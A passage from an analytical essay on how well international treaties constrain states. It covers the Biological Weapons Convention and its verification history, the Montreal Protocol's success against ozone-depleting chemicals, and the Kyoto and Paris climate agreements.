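Visits took place in 1993 and 1994, but the arrangement had collapsed by about 1996. Russia insisted on equal access, inspected drug company plants in the United States and Britain, and treated some of what it found as suspicious. The companies resented the visits. Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors. The Russian government later retreated from Yeltsin's account. The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak* notes that Russia still treats the cause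 of the outbreak as an open question.

Iraq and South Africa also had secret programmes, both much smaller.

| Country | Status under the Convention | How the programme came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Member from 1975 | The Sverdlovsk outbreak, two senior defectors and Yeltsin's admission |
| Iraq (about 1985–91) | Signed in 1972, but became a member only in 1991 | UN inspectors, then the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law in 1995 |
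| South Africa (from 1981 to the early 1990s) | Member from 1975 | Foreign intelligence, the arrest of the project's head in 1997 and public hearings in 1998 |

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. The UN inspectors sent afterwards had far greater powers than any treaty would give inspectors, and they still needed four years to make Iraq admit to the programme. But their own evidence, records of imported supplies in quantities that hospitals could not have used up, forced a partial admission before Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. South Africa's programme, Project Coast, mostly looked for ways to kill individual opponents of apartheid.

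### In what sense the norm held

Whether the norm against biological weapons survived all this depends on whether it concerns use, possession or what governments will defend in public.

The record is best on the use of biological weapons. Since 1945 governments have accused one another of biological attacks several times, but the evidence has not supported the best-known accusations. During the Korean War, China and North Korea accused the United States, and Soviet documents that surfaced in the 1990s indicate that officials faked the evidence. In 1981 the United States accused Soviet-backed forces in South-East Asia of spraying a toxin known as "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists showed that the samples were bee droppings. A few cases, such as the anthrax epidemic during Rhodesia's civil war, remain in dispute.

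The most serious confirmed biological attack in recent decades did not come from a state. The anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 infected 22 people and killed five, according to Infection Control Today's *TGen-NAU Study Generates Soviet Anthrax Pathogen Genome*. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory sent them. A treaty between states can at most require each government to police its citizens, and the American government had failed to do that inside its own laboratory.

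The Convention failed badly to prevent possession of biological weapons. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that looked after the treaty's official documents, violated it on an enormous scale for nearly twenty years. In the 1990s American officials suspected about a dozen states of having programmes. Some of those suspicions proved wrong, most famously about Iraq in 2003, and recent American accusations of active programmes name only Russia and North Korea. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) argues that the weapons never became as widespread as commentators had feared, and gives the Convention much of the credit. It seems right about the spread of the weapons, but the Convention's role is hard to test because nobody knows how many states would have built them without a treaty.

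No government openly defends having biological weapons, whereas most of the nine nuclear-armed states justify their arsenals as a deterrent. States accused of violating the Convention deny it. On the Convention's fiftieth anniversary in March 2025, the American government called the use of biological weapons "by anyone at any time" unacceptable, in a statement that Scoop published as *Commemorating The 50th Anniversary Of The Biological Weapons Convention*.

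The Soviet Union easily denied its biological weapons programme for years, but having to lie had drawbacks. A weapon that a government denies having cannot deter anyone, and generals cannot openly train armies to use it. Anyone who knows the secret can also expose it. The norm against biological weapons made Pasechnik's and Alibek's revelations embarrassing enough that Yeltsin chose to disown the programme, though by then he also badly needed Western goodwill.

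### Did states just give up a weapon they did not want?

A sceptic can say that the treaty required governments to give up almost nothing useful. Armies want weapons that work quickly, on a chosen target, without harming their own side. Germs do none of this well, and Nixon's officials made much the same argument. Chemical weapons support the sceptic's case, since armies valued them more and governments did not agree a treaty banning them until 1993.

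This probably explains why the United States and Britain gave up the weapons. It does not fit the Soviet Union, which already had thousands of nuclear warheads and still spent heavily on biological weapons for decades. It also does not fit weaker states, which had the most to gain from a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons. Iraq built biological weapons but did not use them in 1991, after the United States had threatened severe retaliation, so deterrence may explain more of its restraint than the norm does.

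The military value of biological weapons can also change. Advances in biology could make them easier to control, and a ban that held because armies saw little use for them would then weaken just when it was needed. Members of the convention have tried twice to add better ways to check compliance, first in the 1990s and again since 2022.

### The protocol that collapsed in 2001

The Soviet and Iraqi cases persuaded many governments that the Convention needed an inspection system. Members began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new international organisation would have routinely visited some of these sites, and could have investigated at short notice when one member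 accused another of breaking the Convention.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that no amendment could make it acceptable. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that it would not catch determined cheats, and that visits would endanger the secrets of American biodefence laboratories and drug companies. That December John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, asked the other members to end the negotiating group's mandate.

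The first objection had some force. The 1991 visits to Biopreparat had raised suspicion without producing proof, and visits under the proposed protocol would have been less intrusive than the UN's in Iraq. But visits that cannot prove guilt may still deter, because a government must worry that someone will notice something odd and ask for an investigation. The Convention did not provide for any visits, so outsiders depended on accidents and defectors for evidence of violations.

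The second objection reflects a problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control generally, that inspectors learn things a state has good reason to hide. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial parts and tested a model of a Soviet bomb. Officials described both projects as defensive research. Inspectors might have disagreed, and some arms control specialists suspected that the refusal was partly meant to avoid such questions.

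The United States was the only country to reject the draft outright, but others had weakened it. China, Iran and several developing countries used the talks to attack Western controls on exports of biological equipment, and Russia sought definitions that would have narrowed the ban. Some delegations were probably glad to let the United States take the blame.

### The working group since 2022

Members agreed in 2022 to discuss verification again, after 21 years of deadlock. They set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the Convention, including "possible legally-binding measures", and gave it until the end of 2026. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a recommendation.

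The group was originally due to finish by the end of 2025, but CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the December session ended without a final report. The annual meeting of members that followed lasted a day, because Russia blocked its agenda. A session in February 2026 made modest progress. In August delegates spent five days on the remaining text, and by the end they had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft. But no part of it binds anyone until members accept the whole.

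The convention's members have fought over trade restrictions for decades. Importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them biological technology, and exporters want to keep the right to refuse. Russia and Iran have raised the most objections to the draft, though the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in August and objected to accepting money from donors outside the membership. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session* (2026) reports that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

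The last session is due to meet in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a full conference of members would consider its report in 2027. Even a success would be modest. The draft would create one body to advise on scientific developments and another to help members with peaceful biology. It would also open another round of talks about verification, to discuss what might replace the protocol that collapsed 25 years earlier.

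### Trump's proposal to verify with AI

President Trump surprised the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 by announcing that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. Fluegel saw an opportunity, because the country that had blocked verification since 2001 was now asking for it. He advised diplomats to respond to the political signal and worry less about the technical details.

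Little has followed. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, found no American document that explained the system. Speaking about the initiative at a lunchtime event in Geneva in December 2025, Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, suggested that AI could help members fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also said AI could possibly support verification measures one day, but he did not mention AI when he returned to verification in his last paragraph.

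An AI system that compared scientific papers, purchases and satellite pictures might notice things that human analysts miss, but it couldn't replace inspectors. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 laboratories could hide weapons work and 10 of them do. A system that flags 90 per cent of the guilty laboratories and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the innocent ones would pick out 9 guilty and about 500 innocent. Fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged laboratories would be doing anything wrong, and inspectors would have to visit them to find out which.

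The Convention gives nobody the right to make those visits. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to, though it could improve how they compare and interpret information.

### Who accuses whom now

The US State Department has said in its compliance reports since 2021 that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, in violation of the Convention. In 2024 it said the same of North Korea and raised concerns about China and Iran. All four countries deny the allegations. The public versions of the reports give little evidence, so outsiders cannot check the claims. Russia's refusal to open its military laboratories makes the suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it.

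Russia in turn accuses the United States of weapons work at laboratories in Ukraine. In September 2022 it called a formal consultation under the Convention, which 89 countries attended. HSToday's *U.S. Refutes Russia's Claims of Biological Weapons Development in Ukraine* (2022) gives the American position that the laboratories did peaceful public health work. Russia then became the first member to take a complaint to the Security Council. Only China voted with it for an investigation, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The charge looks false, but the episode exposed a flaw in the procedure, since the three Western powers could have vetoed a well-founded complaint just as easily.

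In September 2026 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, repeated the accusation in general terms and called for a binding protocol with effective verification, according to Novosti's *LAVROV UPOZORIO*, a Serbian report that relays Russian state media. Russia risks little by demanding such a protocol, because the United States has resisted one for 25 years. In October, Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states asked the UN Secretary-General to review his separate power to investigate alleged biological attacks, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). The rules for these investigations date from 1990 and may well need updating, but a review would also give those governments a chance to narrow them.

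### The four questions

The Convention was easy to keep for most members, which had never had biological weapons, and for the United States and Britain, which had already decided to do without them. The Soviet Union had more to give up, since its generals wanted the weapons, and it cheated on the Convention.

The Convention did much less to reduce the danger of biological weapons than the record on their use suggests. A contagious disease spread on purpose could kill on a scale that few other weapons match, and for almost two decades the Soviet Union worked on smallpox while belonging to the treaty, and the other members did not stop it. The world was safe from that programme only because Soviet leaders never used it. The Convention did help keep the number of programmes small, and it gave Britain and the United States a rule to invoke when they confronted Moscow.

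Deterrence, doubts about military value and shame all seem to have contributed to the non-use of biological weapons, though no one can say how much each mattered. The reasons the Soviet programme ended are clearer. Defectors exposed it, two powerful governments pressed Moscow in private, and then the Soviet state collapsed. The treaty's own procedures played no part. The programme supports the incapacity premise better than anything in the nuclear record, because a major power secretly broke a promise that concerned everyone's survival, and other states could not prove it for over a decade.

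The Soviet programme probably came closest to disaster by accident. At Sverdlovsk the wind carried the spores away from the city centre, and anthrax rarely spreads from person to person. In 1971, before the treaty, ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and three died. Some researchers blame a weapons test on a nearby island. Soviet doctors contained the outbreak by quarantining the town and vaccinating nearly everyone in it, without telling other countries.

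## The Montreal Protocol and the ozone layer

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments have stopped nearly all production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty resembles the ten-country game more closely than any of the weapons treaties do. Every country benefits from a healthy ozone layer whether or not it helps protect the layer, and in the 1980s most countries could save money by continuing to use the chemicals.

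Ozone in the upper atmosphere, mostly 15 to 35 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. From the 1930s manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators, and later into aerosol sprays, foams and cleaning solvents, because they were cheap, non-flammable and non-toxic. CFCs last for decades, long enough to reach the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart. This releases chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

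The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out this mechanism in 1974. In 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40 per cent in roughly ten years, which nobody had predicted. Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and found that about two thirds of the world's ozone would be gone by 2065.

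### How the treaty works

Twenty-four governments signed the first version of the protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Its requirements were modest. Members had to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century and stop increasing their use of halons, the bromine compounds in some fire extinguishers. Members then tightened the protocol repeatedly. The dates below are for rich countries.

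| Year | What members agreed |
|---|---|
| 1990 | End CFCs and halons by 2000 |
| 1992 | End halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996, and begin limiting HCFCs, the first substitutes for CFCs |
| 1997 | License all imports and exports of the chemicals |
| 2007 | End HCFCs about ten years earlier than planned |
| 2016 | Cut HFCs, the next substitutes, which do not harm ozone but do warm the climate |

The Montreal Protocol's limits were easier to tighten than those of most treaties because members can speed up the schedule for cutting a chemical already covered without new ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

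Poorer countries got about ten extra years to switch. Since 1990 they have also had the Multilateral Fund, which rich members pay into to cover the extra cost. *Expanding the Watch*, a page by the UN's World Meteorological Organization, explains that an executive committee runs the Fund and that UN agencies and the World Bank carry out its projects. The Fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 was a record $965 million.

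The treaty also bars members from trading CFCs with non-members and from importing goods that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. In 1997 members also banned trade in methyl bromide, a pesticide, with countries that had not accepted controls on it (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026).

### What has happened to the chemicals and the ozone

Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, which is very rare for a treaty. According to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), members have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. That figure is based largely on government reports, so measurements of the air are a useful check.

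The last complete assessment by WMO and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) is the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), which NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, helps to produce. It found that chlorine from the controlled chemicals fell by about 15.4 parts per trillion a year in the lower atmosphere between 2016 and 2020, close to what scientists had forecast. Chlorine from short-lived industrial gases that the treaty does not cover rose by 2.1 parts per trillion a year, offsetting about a seventh of that fall. Chlorine takes longer to decline higher in the atmosphere. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* puts the decline over Antarctica at about a third since the peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared.

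The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. In 2025 the hole was among the weakest since 1992, and the season's largest ozone deficit was more than 25 per cent below the 1990–2010 average, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica, prolonged the ozone destruction. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports Newman's estimate that the hole, which measured 10.5 million square miles, would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their peak.

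The 2022 *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 for most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. NASA and NOAA scientists now put the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in the 2070s. The full version of NOAA's 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

### Barrett's explanation: trade

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argues that the trade limits made the treaty self-enforcing. The ten-country game shows how. As before, a country that cuts loses 4, and each cut gives every country 1. Suppose members also refuse certain trade with outsiders, and each member's refusal takes 0.5 from an outsider and nothing from the member. If *n* other countries have joined, a country gets (n + 1) − 4 by joining and n − 0.5n by staying out, so joining is better when n is more than 6.

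| Other countries that have joined | Its payoff if it joins | Its payoff if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 6 | 4.5 |

Once seven others have joined, a country does better by joining too, and each new member increases what the rest lose by staying out. When all ten have joined, a country that leaves sees its payoff drop from 6 to 4.5, so nobody leaves and nobody has to impose a penalty. In the original game, the agreement settled at five members.

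Getting to seven is difficult because the first few countries to join lose by it. A rule that the treaty takes effect only after eight countries ratify it solves this, because early members then risk nothing and the eighth gains 4 by bringing the treaty into force. Without the trade limits, the rule would not be enough, since the last two countries would each gain 3 by staying out. The real treaty had such a rule, which required at least 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption.

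The result depends on the numbers. If each refusal reduced an outsider's payoff by only 0.3, a country facing nine members would get 6.3 by staying out and 6 by joining, and there would be no tipping point. The result also depends on members being willing to carry out the threat. Most trade bans hurt the country that imposes them, so outsiders may not believe the threat. The Montreal Protocol's ban did members little harm and may even have benefited them. Without it, CFC factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold their products back, which would have ruined the environmental gain and the members' producers.

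### Two rival explanations

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) emphasises what the United States stood to gain. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. A country that cuts alone in the game gets back a quarter of what it spends, but on these estimates the United States would have got back more than sixty times what it spent. Estimates that run to 2165 are very uncertain, but they would have to be wrong by about that factor for cutting alone to have been a net loss.

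American behaviour fits this explanation. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. But Britain and France, which had large CFC industries, resisted deep cuts for years. Sunstein's argument explains the behaviour of poor countries even less well, since they used few CFCs, had more urgent uses for their money and often had populations at lower risk of skin cancer.

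The other rival explanation is that the chemical companies had substitutes within reach. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could develop them in about five years if regulation created a market, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Producers could expect to earn more from new, patented chemicals than from old ones that anyone could make. But DuPont had largely abandoned its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it when regulation looked likely again. The policy scholar Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), concludes that substitutes were mostly a result of the controls. Users also found solutions that the CFC makers did not sell, such as cleaning circuit boards with water. Cheap substitutes explain why members kept tightening the schedule after 1987 better than they explain why members agreed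 to one at all.

Of the three explanations, Barrett's best accounts for why every country joined, although the evidence for it is indirect. Members rarely had to use the trade limits, which could mean either that the threat worked or that it was unnecessary. South Korea is the clearest case for Barrett's explanation. It was expanding its CFC industry, exported cars and refrigerators to members, and joined in 1992 as the limits on such goods took effect. China and India are harder to classify because both refused to join until the Multilateral Fund existed, then joined soon afterwards.

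In the game, a payment can persuade a country to join just as a trade threat can. A country that cuts loses 3 on balance but gives the other nine countries 1 each, so they could pay it 4 to join and still gain 5 between them. The Fund and the trade limits arrived at nearly the same time, so nobody can say precisely how much each contributed. American self-interest probably explains why there was a serious treaty to join, and the money and the trade limits together explain why poorer countries joined it.

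### The illegal CFC-11

Members had dealt with open violations before. In 1995 Russia told them that it could not meet the 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs. They gave Russia money to close its CFC factories, on conditions that included limits on its exports, and it closed the last factory in 2000.

A secret violation was a better test of the protocol, which required all countries to stop making CFCs by 2010, apart from a few exempt uses. The concentration of CFC-11, which was used to make insulating foam, should then have declined steadily, with old foam and refrigerators as the main remaining sources. Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that from 2012 its concentration at remote stations fell only about half as fast as before. The difference in concentration between the northern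 and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new source in the north. They concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again, although changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions.

In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and his colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They used measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which pick up pollution blown from the mainland, and modelled the winds to work out where it came from. They found no sign of an increase elsewhere, but large parts of the world had no station close enough to detect one. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported that Chinese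 foam companies admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

China's government inspected factories and promised tougher enforcement, though it said it had found only small illegal operations. Two papers in 2021, one by Montzka's group and one led by Sunyoung Park, showed that emissions had fallen again. The table gives emissions in tonnes a year.

| Study | What it compared | Change | Level afterwards |
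|---|---|---|---|
| Montzka and colleagues (2018) | World, after 2012 and before | +13,000 (± 5,000), about 25 per cent | Not applicable |
| Rigby and colleagues (2019) | Eastern China, 2014–17 and 2008–12 | +7,000 (± 3,000), at least 40 to 60 per cent of the world's increase | Not applicable |
| Montzka and colleagues (2021) | World, 2019 and 2018 | −18,000 (± 6,000) | 52,000 |
| Park and colleagues (2021) | Eastern China, 2019 and 2014–17 | −10,000 (± 3,000) | 5,000 |

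At their height, the extra CFC-11 emissions were only about 4 per cent of the world's peak emissions of the gas in the late 1980s. Some of the CFC-11 the factories made is still in building foam, however, and will leak for decades. Park and colleagues estimate that eastern China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than it did before 2013. According to NOAA's assessment, gaps in the monitoring network also make it impossible to tell whether all the unexpected emissions have ended.

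Cheating went on for about six years before anyone published evidence of it, then stopped soon afterwards. That is a far better result than the Biological Weapons Convention achieved against the Soviet programme. Much of the difference is that a banned gas mixes into air that any country can sample, so detecting it did not require inspectors or defectors. No member imposed a trade penalty on China, whose government had little to gain from protecting small foam companies and risked its reputation by doing so.

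This kind of detection could get worse. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery.

### Legal emissions and the Kigali Amendment

Some of the remaining damage to the ozone layer comes from chemicals that the treaty permits. It exempts feedstocks, which manufacturers use up as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, conclude that emissions from feedstocks are delaying the recovery. Feedstock use has risen by 163 per cent since 2000, and the delay could be about seven years, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Earth Negotiations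 Bulletin (2025) reported that members discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but could not agree on what to do.

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extends the treaty to a different problem, the warming that HFCs cause. Rich countries must cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries froze their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80 per cent by 2045, while India and some other hot countries have until 2047 to cut it by 85 per cent. NOAA estimates that the amendment will prevent 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

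The amendment came into force in 2019, and 164 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified it by September 2025, according to WMO. Malta has since ratified it, so all European Union members now have, according to UNEP's *OzoNews Volume XXVI* (2026). Iran has not ratified it, and an official there blamed American and Israeli attacks for the delay, according to Tehran Times' *MOP38*. The ban on trading HFCs with non-members does not start until 2033. Most countries ratified long before then, which suggests that trade is not their only reason for joining, though some may have been thinking ahead. Developing countries also need to ratify to receive the Fund's full support.

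Members met in Kigali in November 2026 and adopted the Fund's budget for 2027 to 2029. The treaty's technical panel had estimated that the Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, well above the previous record, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. KT Press' *Rwanda PM* (2026) adds that the Fund has approved HFC plans for at least 91 developing countries. Compliance will be harder to judge than it was for CFCs, because many countries may go on using some HFCs. One HFC, HFC-23, is mainly a by-product of making another chemical, and its emissions are up to eight times what NOAA's assessment expected.

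### The four questions

Governments gave up chemicals that their industries and households used every day. This was a greater sacrifice than renouncing germ weapons, but it turned out to be small. A few thousand companies made or used most of the chemicals, substitutes appeared quickly, and the Fund paid for much of the change in poorer countries. Someone who broke the rules could save only a little money on foam. Every economy depends far more on fossil fuels, which is one reason governments have found climate agreements harder.

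This is the best result of the cases so far, relative to the danger. The world will avoid the loss of two thirds of its ozone that Newman simulated, although the existing damage will take until at least the 2060s to heal. States achieved this while facing the incentives of Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerability, in which many actors each do slight harm. The incapacity premise therefore cannot be true of every global problem of that kind.

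No authority above states enforced the agreement. Self-interest, trade limits, payments and cheap substitutes all encouraged states to comply. This makes the agreement likely to last, but also weaker evidence about problems where these incentives do not align.

The 1987 agreement was nearly much weaker. Some members of President Reagan's cabinet opposed it, and the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead. Reagan overruled them. The ozone layer had a closer escape that had nothing to do with diplomacy. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that industry could have developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Because bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine, he thought this would have caused an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before scientists knew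 enough to identify the cause. He concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky.

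## Climate agreements from Kyoto to Paris

Climate change poses the same kind of problem as ozone depletion, but fossil fuels supply about four fifths of the world's energy, so cutting emissions costs far more. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for rich countries, while the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets every country choose its own target. Both belong to the UN climate convention of 1992, whose members meet at a yearly conference called a COP.

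| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with targets | Rich and former communist countries | All members |
| Who sets the targets | Negotiators, in the treaty | Each government, every five years |
| Legal duty | Meet the target | Submit a target, pursue policies towards it and report progress |
| If a country misses its target | It must make up the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, in the next period | Experts review its reports, but there is no penalty |

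### Kyoto's binding targets

Under Kyoto, the countries with targets promised to cut their combined emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level, on average over 2008 to 2012. They could meet part of this target by buying spare allowances from one another or by paying for cuts in poorer countries. China, India and other developing countries had no emission limits, because rich countries had caused most of the past emissions.

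Kyoto's exemption of developing countries from binding targets gave American opponents their main argument. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would bind the United States without also binding developing countries. President Clinton's government signed Kyoto but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The treaty still took effect in 2005 because Russia ratified it in 2004.

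The penalty did not make Canada comply. It had promised to cut emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but they rose well above that level. In December 2011 its government announced that it would leave the treaty, saying that it would otherwise have to spend about 14 billion Canadian dollars on other countries' allowances. Nobody had the power to stop Canada from leaving. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in but refused new targets for 2013 to 2020, and the countries that accepted them produced less than 15 per cent of the world's emissions.

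Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, found that all 36 countries that took full part in the first period complied, and that only nine needed to buy allowances or credits to do so. But Russia, Ukraine and other former communist countries had limits far above their actual emissions, because their heavy industry had collapsed before the treaty was negotiated. The 2008 financial crisis also reduced emissions in many of the others.

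Countries that were going to cut emissions anyway may have been more willing to accept a Kyoto target, which would make the treaty look more effective than it was. To deal with this, Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would ratify Kyoto, since joining the court reflects a general willingness to join treaties but should not affect emissions. They found that Kyoto targets reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7 per cent, but found no reduction in its carbon footprint, which includes the emissions from making its imports. The countries with targets had apparently imported more of their carbon-intensive goods.

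Later studies compared members with a weighted mix of countries without targets whose combined emissions had previously followed the same path. *The Kyoto protocol* (Maamoun, 2019) again estimated a cut of about 7 per cent, but *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (Almer and Winkler, 2017) found very little effect among the major emitters. If the members with targets produced a quarter of the world's emissions, even a 7 per cent cut would have reduced the total by less than 2 per cent, and some of that reduction came from emissions moving abroad.

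### Paris's self-set pledges

The Paris negotiators gave up on binding targets to get everyone to join. Members agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Every five years, each government submits a pledge that should be stronger than its last. Members also assess their collective progress every five years. The designers hoped publicity and pressure from other governments would strengthen the pledges over time.

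Governments have been slow to submit even the pledges the Paris Agreement requires. Targets for 2035 were originally due in February 2025, but by the extended deadline that September, only 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced one, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. By October 2026, about two thirds had.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017. It took effect in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined three months later. Trump withdrew again when he returned to office, effective January 2026, and that month he ordered the United States out of the 1992 convention. No other country left after the first withdrawal. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's, as demand for electricity grew and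 power companies burned more coal, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

### Emissions and warming in 2026

UNEP reports each year on the gap between what governments have promised and what the Paris goals require. The 2026 edition, whose summary appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), put greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024. The estimate is too uncertain to tell whether emissions have peaked. Emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since then. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

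UNEP has also given up on keeping warming below 1.5°C throughout the century. It now thinks the best available outcome is a peak of 1.7 to 1.8°C, followed by a return to 1.5°C by 2100. This would require cutting emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, while staying below 2°C would require a cut of 24 per cent. Governments' pledges, if fully carried out, would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent. The return to 1.5°C also depends on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and nobody knows whether that is feasible.

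The table shows the warming UNEP expected by 2100 in its last three editions.

| Edition | If current policies continue | If governments carry out their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.5–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025), which attributes some of the improvement between those years to changes in method. Those for 2026 come from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The outlook under the pledges worsened in 2026 partly because UNEP revised its figures for past emissions and partly because it stopped counting the American pledge. If every government also met its longer-term promise to reach net-zero emissions, warming would be about 2.1°C.

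The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) is slightly more encouraging. It projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles met two thirds of the growth in energy demand. But the war with Iran also contributed to the fall by disrupting oil supplies, so a single year's decline is weak evidence about the trend. Total carbon dioxide emissions, which include those from deforestation, will probably rise to 43.3 billion tonnes.

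### Bostrom's 3 degrees

UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, close to the 3°C or so that Bostrom took to be the real prospect when he imagined "worse global warming" in 2019. This similarity doesn't show that governments have achieved nothing since, because the two numbers measure different things. Bostrom used a round figure in a thought experiment about how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide. UNEP's projection assumes that governments keep their existing policies, and UNEP usually quotes the level that warming has a two-in-three chance of staying below.

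A fairer comparison is with UNEP's report from the year Bostrom published, which projected 3.2°C of warming even if governments kept their pledges, compared with 2.6°C now. Part of the drop comes from better methods, but the new figure is lower even though it leaves out the American pledge. Comparisons with older forecasts tend to overstate governments' progress. According to e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, scientists warned before the Paris Agreement that the world could warm by as much as 5°C. That was the upper end of the range, and it assumed growth in coal use that many energy researchers now consider unrealistic.

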